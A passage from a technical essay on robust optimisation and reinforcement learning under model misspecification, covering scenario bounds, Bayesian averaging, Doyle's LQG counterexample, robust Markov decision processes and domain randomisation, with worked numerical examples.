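The practical value of these bounds is less clear. They include an error allowance proportional to $q^{9/4}/\sqrt n$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of samples, and the constant is unknown. With five parameters and a constant of 1, the allowance exceeds 1 until there are about 1,400 samples. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bounds are uninformative below that sample size. The paper supports using integrated fitting when a planner distrusts the model and has plenty of data, but it doesn't show which method a vendor with 30 days of records should use.

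### Constraints checked on sampled scenarios

The scenario approach uses scenarios to enforce a limit instead of to compute an average. Let $x^*$ be the cheapest decision that satisfies the constraint in all $N$ scenarios drawn from a generator $\mathbb Q$, and let $p_{\mathbb Q}(x^*)$ be the probability that it violates the constraint in a new one. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, with $d$ decision variables,

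$$\mathbb P\big[p_{\mathbb Q}(x^*)>\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The scenarios must be independent, the problem must be convex in the decision, and every sample must give a single best solution. Convexity ensures that at most $d$ of the sampled constraints determine the solution, so the planner could drop the rest without changing it.

The proof is short when there is one decision variable. Suppose the factory with 100 jobs simulates $N$ days and reserves enough hours for the longest. The chance of an overrun exceeds 5% only if none of the simulated days was among the longest 5%, which has probability at most $0.95^N$, or 4.8% with 59 scenarios. A problem with ten decision variables needs 311 scenarios for the same assurance.

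Now let real conditions follow another distribution, $P^*$. The total variation distance between $P^*$ and $\mathbb Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Violating the constraint is an event, so if the distance is at most $\delta$,

$$p_{P^*}(x^*)\ \le\ p_{\mathbb Q}(x^*)+\delta.$$

With the same confidence as before, the real chance of a violation is therefore at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Drawing more scenarios reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

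For example, suppose the generator treats errors in job times as independent, which is right on nine days in ten. On the other days, hard metal makes every job take 2.2 hours. The total variation distance is then at most 0.1, and the 59 scenarios guarantee an overrun chance of at most 15%. Even with a million scenarios, the simulated totals will stay well below 220 hours, so the factory will still overrun on one day in ten.

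This bound covers hard constraints, which the Lipschitz bound did not. But total variation ignores how close two job times are. If the generator produces only job times of exactly 1.8 or 2.2 hours and every real job takes 0.0001 hours longer, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, however little the delay matters. The planner also needs a source for $\delta$ other than the generator.

### Bayesian averaging

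A Bayesian planner averages over several models, weighting each by its probability given the data. This can protect against relying on a single wrong model when there is little data, but with a lot of data, nearly all the weight usually moves to one model.

Suppose the vendor considers two models of demand, A and B, and neither is right.

| | Demand 70 | Demand 100 | Demand 130 | KL divergence from the truth | Best order |
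|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| Model A | 34% | 34% | 32% | 0.036 | 130 |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.115 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule, each day's demand multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave it. After $n$ days, the odds have typically grown by a factor of about

$$e^{\,n(0.115-0.036)}=e^{0.079n}.$$

Model A ranks higher because it is closer to the truth overall. But the vendor's choice between 100 and 130 papers depends only on whether the probability that demand is 130 exceeds 30%, and model A's estimate is on the wrong side of that threshold.

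A vendor who starts with equal weights gives demand of 130 a probability of 26% and correctly orders 100. The vendor switches to 130 once the odds for model A pass five to one, which typically takes about 20 days. After a year of data, the probability that the vendor is ordering 130 is more than 99%, and that order earns 550 a day instead of 580. Integrated fitting would eventually choose model B, since it scores each model by the profit from the orders that model leads to.

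More data made this vendor's decision worse because none of the models was the true one. Adding a more flexible model would help, but the planner would first have to suspect that the existing models were wrong.

### A robust set around a Bayesian model

One response is to put an ambiguity set around the Bayesian average. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) argue in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* that this works badly with an ordinary posterior. If the posterior concentrates in the wrong place, the planner needs a large radius to reach the true distribution, and the set then includes many implausible distributions.

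Their method, DRO-RoBAS, changes both the centre of the set and the distance measure. It starts from uncertainty about the true distribution instead of about the model's parameters. In the simplest version, the planner gives the recorded data random weights and finds the model closest to the reweighted data. The planner repeats this many times, averages the resulting models to get the nominal distribution, and then solves the usual DRO problem around it.

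Both steps use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares the averages of many test functions under two distributions and takes the largest gap. The usual test functions are bounded, so a single extreme observation can change the distance only slightly, though it can greatly change a maximum-likelihood fit.

Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal data to which they add 20% outliers. They compare the true distribution with a "pathological" one whose mean is too high. The KL divergence from the ordinary Bayesian average is 0.38 for the true distribution and 0.18 for the pathological one, so any set large enough to include the true distribution also includes the pathological one. With DRO-RoBAS, the distances are 0.55 for the true distribution and 0.65 for the pathological one, so a set of radius 0.6 includes only the true one.

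In the reported experiments, DRO-RoBAS performed better on new data than other Bayesian DRO methods and DRO centred on the data, in newsvendor and portfolio problems with several kinds of misspecification. This is encouraging, but the outlier example assumes that the outliers are mistakes and that future data will not contain them. Discounting a recorded demand of 1,000 makes sense if it is a typing error, but if 1,000 people came for a festival that will return next year, discounting it may leave the newsvendor unprepared.

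### Optimal on average, with no margin for error

A modest error in the newsvendor's model causes a modest loss, but in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control a tiny error can be catastrophic. LQG is a standard control-engineering method for steering a system when disturbances and sensor readings are random. The controller minimises the long-run average penalty over all the random noise, so it averages over scenarios without sampling error.

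John Doyle's 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for error in the model.

His counterexample has two state variables that grow without limit unless the controller acts:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $u$ is the control signal, $w$ is the random disturbance, and $y$ is the only measurement, which includes sensor noise $v$. The number $m$ is how strongly the control acts, and the model assumes $m=1$.

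The designer chooses a weight $\kappa$ on the squared sum $(x_1+x_2)^2$, relative to the cost of control effort. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal controller then has a feedback gain $f$ and an estimation gain $g$, given by

$$f=2+\sqrt{4+\kappa},\qquad g=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

A linear system of this kind is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is $1+(1-m)fg$, so stability requires

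$$m<1+\frac1{fg}.$$

Both gains are at least 4, so the controller can never tolerate a control strength more than 6.25% above the modelled one. If $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, both gains are 10 and the limit is 1%. Larger values of $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Beyond the limit, the state grows without bound and the average cost is infinite, although the same controller has the lowest possible average cost when $m=1$.

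Doyle's example shows only that some LQG controllers are fragile. The corresponding optimal controller with exact measurements of the whole state stays stable for any control strength above half the modelled value. This guarantee disappears when the controller must estimate the state from a noisy measurement, because its estimator relies on the same wrong model.

The average in this problem covers every possible disturbance but only one value of $m$. If the designer also averaged over values of $m$ up to 1.02, the controller with gains of 10 would have an infinite average cost, so the designer would reject it. Engineers who train robot controllers across many randomised simulators use the same idea, but they too must choose which quantities to vary and how far.

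## What does a robust Markov decision process guarantee about a policy?

The newsvendor's problem mostly concerned one order at a time. A machine operator or a robot makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which the next is made. A small error in the model can then worsen the outcome at every step.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state $s$, the planner takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, $\pi$, specifies what to do in each state, and its value is the expected total reward

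$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale rewards to between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum value is 100.

The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

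$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In words, the value of acting well from now on is today's reward plus the discounted value of acting well from wherever the system goes next. A planner can solve the equation by guessing the values and repeatedly replacing them with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

All of this assumes that $P$ is known. Planners usually have only rough estimates of the transition probabilities, and the best policy can be very sensitive to them (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*).

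### The robust Bellman equation

Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Iyengar (2002) in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaced the single model with a set of models. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that the planner wants protection against. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over all models built from these sets, as if an adversary picked the transition probabilities to minimise what the policy earns.

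Suppose that $V(s')$ is the best worst-case value available from each possible next state. When the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the adversary chooses a distribution from $\mathcal U(s,a)$. That choice places no restriction on what the adversary can do in any other state, so the worst one is simply the one with the lowest expected $V$. The planner then picks the action that does best against it:

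$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Repeated updating still works, because if every $V(s')$ changes by at most $\epsilon$, each minimum also changes by at most $\epsilon$. For sets based on the KL divergence, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that solving the robust equation has the same worst-case computational complexity as solving the ordinary Bellman equation.

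### One update for a machine that can break

A factory machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Running it at full speed earns 1 and breaks it 10% of the time. Running it gently earns 0.9 and breaks it 5% of the time. A repair earns nothing and succeeds 90% of the time. Under this nominal model, full speed is best, and its value is 9.1 starting from a working machine and 8.1 starting from a broken one.

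Now let each $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the nominal one. The adversary can then move up to 10 percentage points of probability. (With more than two states, it would take the probability from the most valuable next states and give it to the least valuable.) Starting from the nominal values, one robust update gives:

- Full speed: $1+0.9\,(0.8\times9.1+0.2\times8.1)=9.01$.
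- Gentle running: $0.9+0.9\,(0.85\times9.1+0.15\times8.1)=8.955$.
- Repair: $0+0.9\,(0.8\times9.1+0.2\times8.1)=8.01$.

The new values are 9.01 and 8.01. Further updates bring them down to 8.2 and 7.2, which are the certified values.

Full speed is still the best action. With two states, an equal radius lowers every action's score by the same amount unless a probability reaches 0 or 1, so the robust policy is the nominal policy with a lower certificate. To get a different decision, the planner has to give better-understood actions a smaller radius. If years of gentle running justify a radius of 0.02 for that action, its worst breakdown rate is 7% and its score is 9.027, which is higher than full speed's. The robust policy then runs the machine gently and has a certified value of 8.36. If the nominal model is right, the value of this policy is about 0.5 lower than that of running at full speed.

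### When one hidden condition drives everything

The derivation assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Iyengar named this assumption rectangularity. It makes the problem solvable one state at a time, but it also lets the adversary combine conditions that cannot occur together.

Suppose a drone flies a parcel to a customer and returns. The wind blows either towards the customer or away all day. A flight against the wind fails 20% of the time, and a flight with the wind never fails. One of the two flights is always against the wind, so the round trip succeeds 80% of the time. But the outward and return flights involve different states, so under rectangularity the adversary can choose the wind separately for each flight and set it against both. The certified chance of success is then 64%. For five round trips in a row, the certified chance is 11%, while the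 real chance is 33%.

The certificate is true but too low, which can lead to a worse decision. For example, if a van completes 70% of its trips, the robust method chooses the van even though the drone is better whatever the wind direction. A rectangular set is the sequential version of the factory's box set, which allowed every job to run late at once.

The planner could instead allow only the two real possibilities, east wind all day or west wind all day. The best policy may then depend on past transitions. An easy outward flight reveals that the return will be against the wind, so the planner may prefer to collect the drone by van. With a rectangular set, past transitions give no such information.

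Large sets with linked probabilities also make the worst case hard to compute. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), even finding the worst case for one fixed policy may be strongly NP-hard when the set has no special structure. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the construction behind this result, a system with only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The adversary picks $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 that determine the transitions, subject to linear constraints that link them. Finding the worst case would reveal whether the constraints can be met with every number equal to 0 or 1, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

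That paper's own sets have a single overall constraint, much like the budget $\Gamma$ on how many jobs could run late, so they avoid the long list of constraints that the hardness proof depends on. Another compromise, s-rectangularity, links the probabilities for different actions in the same state but keeps states separate. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets* notes that a Bellman-type equation still works under s-rectangularity. This compromise would not help the drone, because its two flights start from different states.

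A third option, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from a small number $r$ of shared factors and lets the adversary vary those factors. It can represent a common cause more accurately, but such models are intractable in general, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field.

### Fixed and changing adversaries

A machine wears out and the wind can turn, so it matters whether the guarantee assumes one fixed model. With rectangular sets it does not. Let $V$ be the certified value of the robust policy. By the robust Bellman equation, for the action $a$ that the policy takes in state $s$,

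$$V(s)\ \le\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal U(s,a).$$

Applying this at each step, with whatever probabilities really hold at that step, shows that $V(s_0)$ is at most the expected discounted reward over the first $T$ steps plus $\gamma^T$ times the expected value of the state reached. The last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the policy's real expected discounted reward is at least $V(s_0)$.

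This argument still holds if the probabilities change over time, or even depend on the whole history, provided that at every step they lie in the set for the current state and action. Allowing them to change doesn't lower the certificate, because the adversary's best response is to use the same worst distribution every time the system returns to a state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with fixed-length episodes, in which the transition model can differ at each step.

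Without rectangularity, the two cases give different guarantees. The drone's 80% guarantee assumes that the wind is constant. If the wind can change direction at midday, the correct figure is 64%, and the rectangular certificate was not too pessimistic.

The uncertainty sets must contain the true parameters at every state the policy reaches, which is hard to ensure when the sets are built from data. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build one confidence region that contains all the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. A planner who instead builds a separate 95% set for each of 1,000 state-action pairs should expect about 50 of them to exclude the true values. As with any set built from data, the probability $1-\beta$ applies only if the system has not changed since the data were collected.

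### The loss outside the set

The same argument shows what happens when coverage fails. Suppose that at each step the real transition probabilities are within total variation distance $\delta$ of some distribution in $\mathcal U(s,a)$. Moving a fraction $\delta$ of the probability can lower the expected value of the next state by at most $\delta$ times the gap between the best and worst states. That gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

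$$V(s)\ \le\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{true}}(s')\,V(s')+\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Following the real system step by step adds up these extra terms, with the usual discounting, and gives

$$V^\pi_{\text{true}}(s)\ \ge\ V(s)-\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much a single bad transition can reduce the return, and the other reflects how many chances one has to occur. At $\gamma=0.99$, an excess error of 0.001 per step allows a loss of 9.9 out of a maximum of 100.

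The actual loss can come close to this bound. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step, and the planner's only model assumes it runs forever, which gives it a value of 100. If the machine actually has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking beyond repair, its value is 91. If $\gamma=0.999$ instead, the same error reduces the machine's value from 1,000 to about 500. The bound is then no longer informative, because it allows a loss of 999.

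As in the newsvendor problem, the loss from a shift is proportional to its size, but in a Markov decision process the multiplier grows with the square of the planning horizon. A simulator that looks accurate over one step can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a policy's long-run value.

A larger set makes the certificate less sensitive to further errors. If every set has total variation radius $\sigma$, the adversary can always send the system to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, which limits how much better any other state can be. The gap between the best and worst states is then at most

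$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.05$, this is about 17 instead of 100, and an excess error of 0.001 lowers the value by at most 1.7 instead of 9.9. But protecting the same machine against a 5% chance of permanent breakdown at every step also reduces its certified value to only 17, because a machine that breaks this often lasts about 20 steps on average. A radius that looks modest for one step may therefore be far too cautious over a long horizon.

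### What robustness costs in data

A planner who doesn't know the nominal model has to learn it from samples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the planner chooses. They ask how many samples a planner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

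With $S$ states and $A$ actions, ordinary learning needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a total variation set of radius $\sigma$, robust learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max(1-\gamma,\sigma)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is never more than ordinary learning requires, and at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$ it is about a tenth as much. Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can do much better.

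A stronger guarantee needs less data because the gap between good and bad states is smaller, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. At the extreme, with radius 1, the set contains every possible transition model, and Lu and colleagues note that the planner then needs no samples. Part of the saving in data therefore comes from having an easier target rather than from learning more efficiently.

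With a $\chi^2$ set, the result reverses. For a radius of around 1, robust learning needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as ordinary learning, which is 100 times as much at $\gamma=0.99$.

Rare events help to explain the difference. If the nominal probability of a breakdown is $p$, a $\chi^2$ set of radius $\sigma$ allows it to rise to

$$p+\sqrt{\sigma\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $\sigma=1$, the worst case is about 1%, a hundred times the nominal figure. But a planner who estimates $p$ from 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no breakdowns, in which case the estimated $p$ and the estimated worst case are both zero. Under total variation, the adversary adds the same amount whatever $p$ is, so an error of 0.0001 in the estimate changes the worst case by only 0.0001.

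In both cases, $\varepsilon$ measures how close the policy is to the best robust policy for a set around the simulator. The samples also come from the simulator, so they provide no evidence about whether the set contains the real system.

### States that training never reaches

Many learners cannot start the system in whatever state they like and have to learn by acting in the training environment. Lu and colleagues prove that efficient robust learning can be impossible in this setting. For any algorithm, there is a problem with a total variation uncertainty set of radius $\rho$ on which the total shortfall in robust value over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at least of order $\rho HK$. The average shortfall per episode is therefore at least of order $\rho H$, however long training lasts.

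For example, suppose a walking robot never falls over in training but may fall in use. After a fall, one of two movements gets it up again and the other does nothing. The best robust policy uses the movement that works, but the robot can't learn which one that is because it never gets to try either in training. Lu and colleagues call this problem the "curse of support shift". With a simulator that could start the robot on the ground, it could find the right movement in a few trials.

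They avoid it by assuming that the worst state has a robust value of zero, even under the best policy. For the robot, this would mean that it earns no reward after a fall, so the learner needs no data on what happens there. Under total variation, the adversary's best move is to shift probability to the worst state. If the learner knows that this state is worth zero, the rest of the calculation uses only transitions that occur in training. Their algorithm then needs about $\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

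The assumption suits some problems well, such as Lu and colleagues' model of a shop that reorders stock under shifting demand. That model includes an emergency state from which the shop never recovers. The assumption does not suit a robot that could get up after a fall and carry on, which is where learning to recover would be most useful.

### Limits on cost and risk

Many planners also have to keep some measure of safety above a limit. In a robust constrained MDP, the policy must meet that limit under the worst model in the set and also maximise its worst-case reward. The worst model for safety may differ from the worst model for reward. As a result, the best policy may have to remember the past even when the set is rectangular, as Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*.

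In a two-stage example, the planner first receives, at random, either one unit of reward or one unit of safety. It then chooses which of the two to receive next, and must end up with at least one unit of safety on average. A planner that remembers what it received first can choose the other and always finish with one of each.

Suppose the chance of getting the reward first is anywhere from 40% to 60%. A planner without memory has to choose safety at least 60% of the time, in case chance provides safety in only 40% of runs. It can then choose the reward at most 40% of the time, and chance may also provide the reward in only 40% of runs, so the guaranteed reward is only $0.4+0.4=0.8$.

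Ganguly and Ghosh solve the problem by adding the remaining safety requirement to the state. Their method can fall short of the limit by up to $\varepsilon$ and needs about $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so doubling the episode length $H$ takes 32 times as much data. The safety guarantee requires the real system to lie within a known radius of the simulator at every state-action pair, and the learner must be able to sample each pair.

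A policy's average cost can be low even when one step is disastrous, so Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit the highest cost at any point in a run. They show that a common method of turning the limit into an adjustable penalty may miss the best policy. They propose a replacement objective and prove that the peak cost of its ideal solution exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ for any dynamics inside the set.

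However, their formula for the peak cost averages over random next states, and it matches the true peak only when the system is deterministic. If a policy has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 1 and otherwise costs nothing, the formula gives a peak of about 0.01. The policy therefore meets a limit of 0.05, even though one run in a hundred crashes. To rule out crashes in a random system, the planner would need a limit of zero or a different formula.

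### Problems too large for a table

The results so far mostly assume that the planner can list every state. When there are too many to list, a common approach is to describe each state and action by $d$ known features and assume that the transition probabilities are a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions, with the features as weights. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, put a total variation set around each of these distributions. The worst case then depends on a simple average that linear regression can estimate. KL and $\chi^2$ sets, by contrast, lead to nonlinear formulas that can magnify estimation errors. Liu and Xu also assume a "fail state" that earns nothing and the system cannot leave.

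After $K$ episodes, their policies fall short of the best robust policy by about $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ on average. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of the same order for a method that adjusts the policy gradually and keeps it close to a reference policy. This method can also handle continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel.

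These bounds do not depend on the number of states, but they can still be large. With ten features and ten steps, the formula gives a shortfall of 1, out of a maximum reward of 10, only after about 100 million episodes. (This sets the unknown constant to 1 and ignores logarithms, so it is only a rough guide.)

The assumption about the real system is also strong. Each of its $d$ distributions may differ from the simulator's by no more than the radius, but the weights used to mix them must be the same. Two situations with the same features are identical in the model, so if one is an icy road and the features don't record ice, no choice of radius can distinguish them in the model.

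A planner can also avoid listing all the states by searching ahead from the current one. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) build a robust version of Monte Carlo tree search that allows for errors in both the rewards and the transitions. With $n$ simulated runs, the error in its estimate of the robust value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as in the ordinary version. The radius of the uncertainty set must still be large enough to include the real system, and a longer search does not help in choosing it.

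## When does training on randomised simulators transfer to the real system?

Engineers who train robots usually work with a physics simulator rather than an uncertainty set written down for every state and action. The simulator has adjustable settings, such as friction, mass and motor strength, and the engineers don't know which settings match the real robot. In domain randomisation, they train one policy across many settings and hope it also works on the real system.

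### How a policy can identify its simulator

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it roughly to the real robot.
2. They choose a range for each uncertain setting.
3. At the start of each training episode, the computer draws a value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends.
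4. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward across episodes.
5. The engineers run the finished policy on the real robot without further training.

In 2018, OpenAI used randomised simulators to train a robot hand to manipulate objects, varying both the objects' appearance and physical properties such as friction.

Policies trained this way often have a memory of the episode so far. To see why this matters, suppose a robot has to cross a floor that is equally likely to have good grip or be slippery, and it can't tell which by looking. Running earns 1 per step on good grip and 0 on a slippery floor, while walking earns 0.6 on either. Without memory, the best policy is to walk, because running averages only 0.5. Over 1,000 steps on a floor with good grip, walking earns 400 less than running would.

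A policy with memory can run for one step, notice whether the robot slips, and use the better gait from then on. It loses nothing when the grip is good and only 0.6 when the floor is slippery. The engineers don't have to program this test, because testing the floor raises the average reward, which is what training optimises.

### How large is the sim-to-real gap?

Chen and colleagues model the simulator family as a latent Markov decision process, which is a set of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One is drawn at random for each episode, and the policy doesn't observe which. Chen and colleagues assume training finds the policy with the highest average value across the simulators. The sim-to-real gap is the highest value any policy can achieve on the real system minus the trained policy's value there.

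If the reward at each of $H$ steps is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $H$. How fast it grows with $H$ depends on the family.

| Simulator family | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|
| Finite, and every two simulators differ clearly for some state and action | $\log^3 H$ |
| Finite, but some simulators may be almost identical | $\sqrt H$, up to logarithms |
| Some states cannot be reached again | Can be proportional to $H$ |

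When simulators differ clearly, the chance of mistaking one for another falls exponentially with the number of tests. A mistake can lose up to $H$ in reward, so the policy should test until that chance is about $1/H$, which takes roughly $\log H$ tests. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the first rate from $\log^3H$ to $\log H$.

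Almost identical simulators take longer to tell apart, but confusing them causes a smaller loss per step. If the wrong choice loses $\epsilon$ per step, identifying the right simulator takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, for a total loss of about $1/\epsilon$. If $1/\epsilon^2$ exceeds the episode length $H$, the policy may never identify the right simulator, but it loses at most $\epsilon H$. In both cases, the total loss is at most about $\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can achieve a better rate for every such family.

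Both results assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Suppose instead that running on a slippery floor makes the robot fall, and that it cannot get up. Running is the only way to test the floor, but a fall would ruin the episode, so the policy with the best average performance always walks. On a floor with good grip, this policy falls short of the optimum by $0.4H$. Memory doesn't help, because a robot that never runs can't learn which floor it is on.

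Chen and colleagues obtain their bounds by comparing the trained policy with one that explicitly tests and then acts. Suppose the testing policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator, and let $p_i$ be the probability of drawing simulator $i$. If the real system is one of these simulators, with probability $p$, then

$$p\cdot\mathrm{gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{trained}})\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{gap}_i(\pi_{\text{trained}})\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{gap}_i(\pi_{\text{test}})\ \le\ C.$$

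The first inequality holds because no gap is negative, and the second holds because the trained policy has the highest average value and therefore the lowest average gap. So the real gap is at most $C/p$. With $M$ equally likely simulators, this bound is $MC$.

Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is in the family. If it is not, $p$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose the real floor has good grip for the first few metres and is slippery after that. In every training episode, the first step revealed the grip for the rest of the episode, so the policy did not need to check again. It was also never trained on what to do if the robot starts slipping halfway across.

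With a continuous setting such as friction, the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero, even when the range contains it. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $p$ with the share of simulators close to the real system, and add an allowance for the remaining difference. This requires the policy's value to change smoothly with the settings near the real ones. If the values that count as close cover a tenth of each range, then with five settings only one simulator in 100,000 is close. Doubling every range makes the family more likely to include the real robot, but cuts the share to one in 3.2 million.

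The bounds are also loose. For a finite family, the general bound is $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$, ignoring a constant. With $M=10$ and $D=10$, it falls below the maximum possible gap only when episodes exceed about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 steps a second. The theory explains why memory and randomisation work well together, but its bounds are too loose for an engineer to use to certify a robot.

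### Fitting the family to real data

Ordinary domain randomisation ignores any records the engineers have from the real robot. In offline domain randomisation, they use those records to choose the distribution of settings before training. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the records contain $N$ transitions from state $s_i$ to $s_i'$ after action $a_i$, the method chooses $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to maximise

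$$\sum_{i=1}^N\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a list of settings and $P_\xi$ gives the transition probabilities under them. Each expectation is the probability that a simulator drawn from the distribution would produce the recorded transition.

Fitting the distribution over simulators can reduce the bound $C/p$ by raising $p$, the probability given to the real system. In the example with ten simulators, if fitting raises this probability from one tenth to one half, the bound on the gap becomes five times smaller and is informative after about 50,000 steps instead of 1.7 million.

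Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution concentrates entirely on the true settings as the data grow. With unlimited data, the log-likelihood is highest when the fitted distribution predicts transitions exactly as the real system produces them. The theorem therefore assumes that some settings reproduce the real system and that no other distribution of settings would explain the recorded transitions equally well. It also requires technical conditions, such as bounded ranges and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the settings. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so engineers can't use it to work out how much data they need.

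Whether the second assumption, identifiability, holds depends on where the robot has been. Suppose the simulator has separate settings for grip on dry and wet floors, but the robot has only walked on dry ones. Every value for wet grip then fits the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate still approaches the set of best-fitting distributions, but it could be any of them, including one that puts all its weight on a single arbitrary value for wet grip. Engineers would probably do better to keep a wide range for any setting their data cannot determine.

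### When no setting reproduces reality

A real motor often responds to a command after a short delay, which the simulator may leave out. Suppose that every simulator of a motorised cart has the form

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t+\text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ is the cart's position, $u_t$ is the command and $b$ is the unknown strength of the motor. The real cart has strength 1 but responds one step late, so its movement depends on $u_{t-1}$ instead of $u_t$.

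Fickinger and colleagues note that the fit still converges in such cases, to whichever distribution makes the data most likely. Suppose first that the engineers fit a single value of $b$ to records of commands that averaged zero and did not depend on the cart's position. The estimate converges to the correlation between consecutive commands, because the current command predicts the movement only as far as it correlates with the previous one. If commands changed slowly, with a correlation of 0.9, the fitted strength is 0.9. If each command was independent of the last, the fitted strength is zero, as if the motor did nothing.

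Suppose the engineers get 0.9 and want the cart to return to position zero. In the fitted simulator, the best command is $u_t=-x_t/0.9$, which gets it there in one step, apart from noise. On the real cart, each correction arrives a step late, so

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{x_{t-1}}{0.9}+\text{noise}.$$

The cart's swings grow by about 5% a step, or nearly 200-fold over 100 steps. Knowing the motor's true strength would not be enough to fix this. With $b=1$, the swings would stop growing but not die out.

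Giving the policy memory may make the problem worse. The first command appears to have no effect, and the best explanation among the training simulators is a weak motor, so the policy may push harder.

Offline domain randomisation also fits a spread for $b$. If the simulator's noise level is fixed, this spread does not shrink to zero here, however much data the engineers collect, because varying motor strength is the only way the simulators can account for movements that the current command does not predict. The extra spread might help by accident. If $b$ has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5, a policy of the form $u_t=-kx_t$ brings the cart closest to zero after one simulated step, on average, when $k=0.85$, compared with 1.11 if there were no spread. With $k=0.85$, the real cart's swings die out, although the simulators would still give the engineers no reason to suspect a delay.

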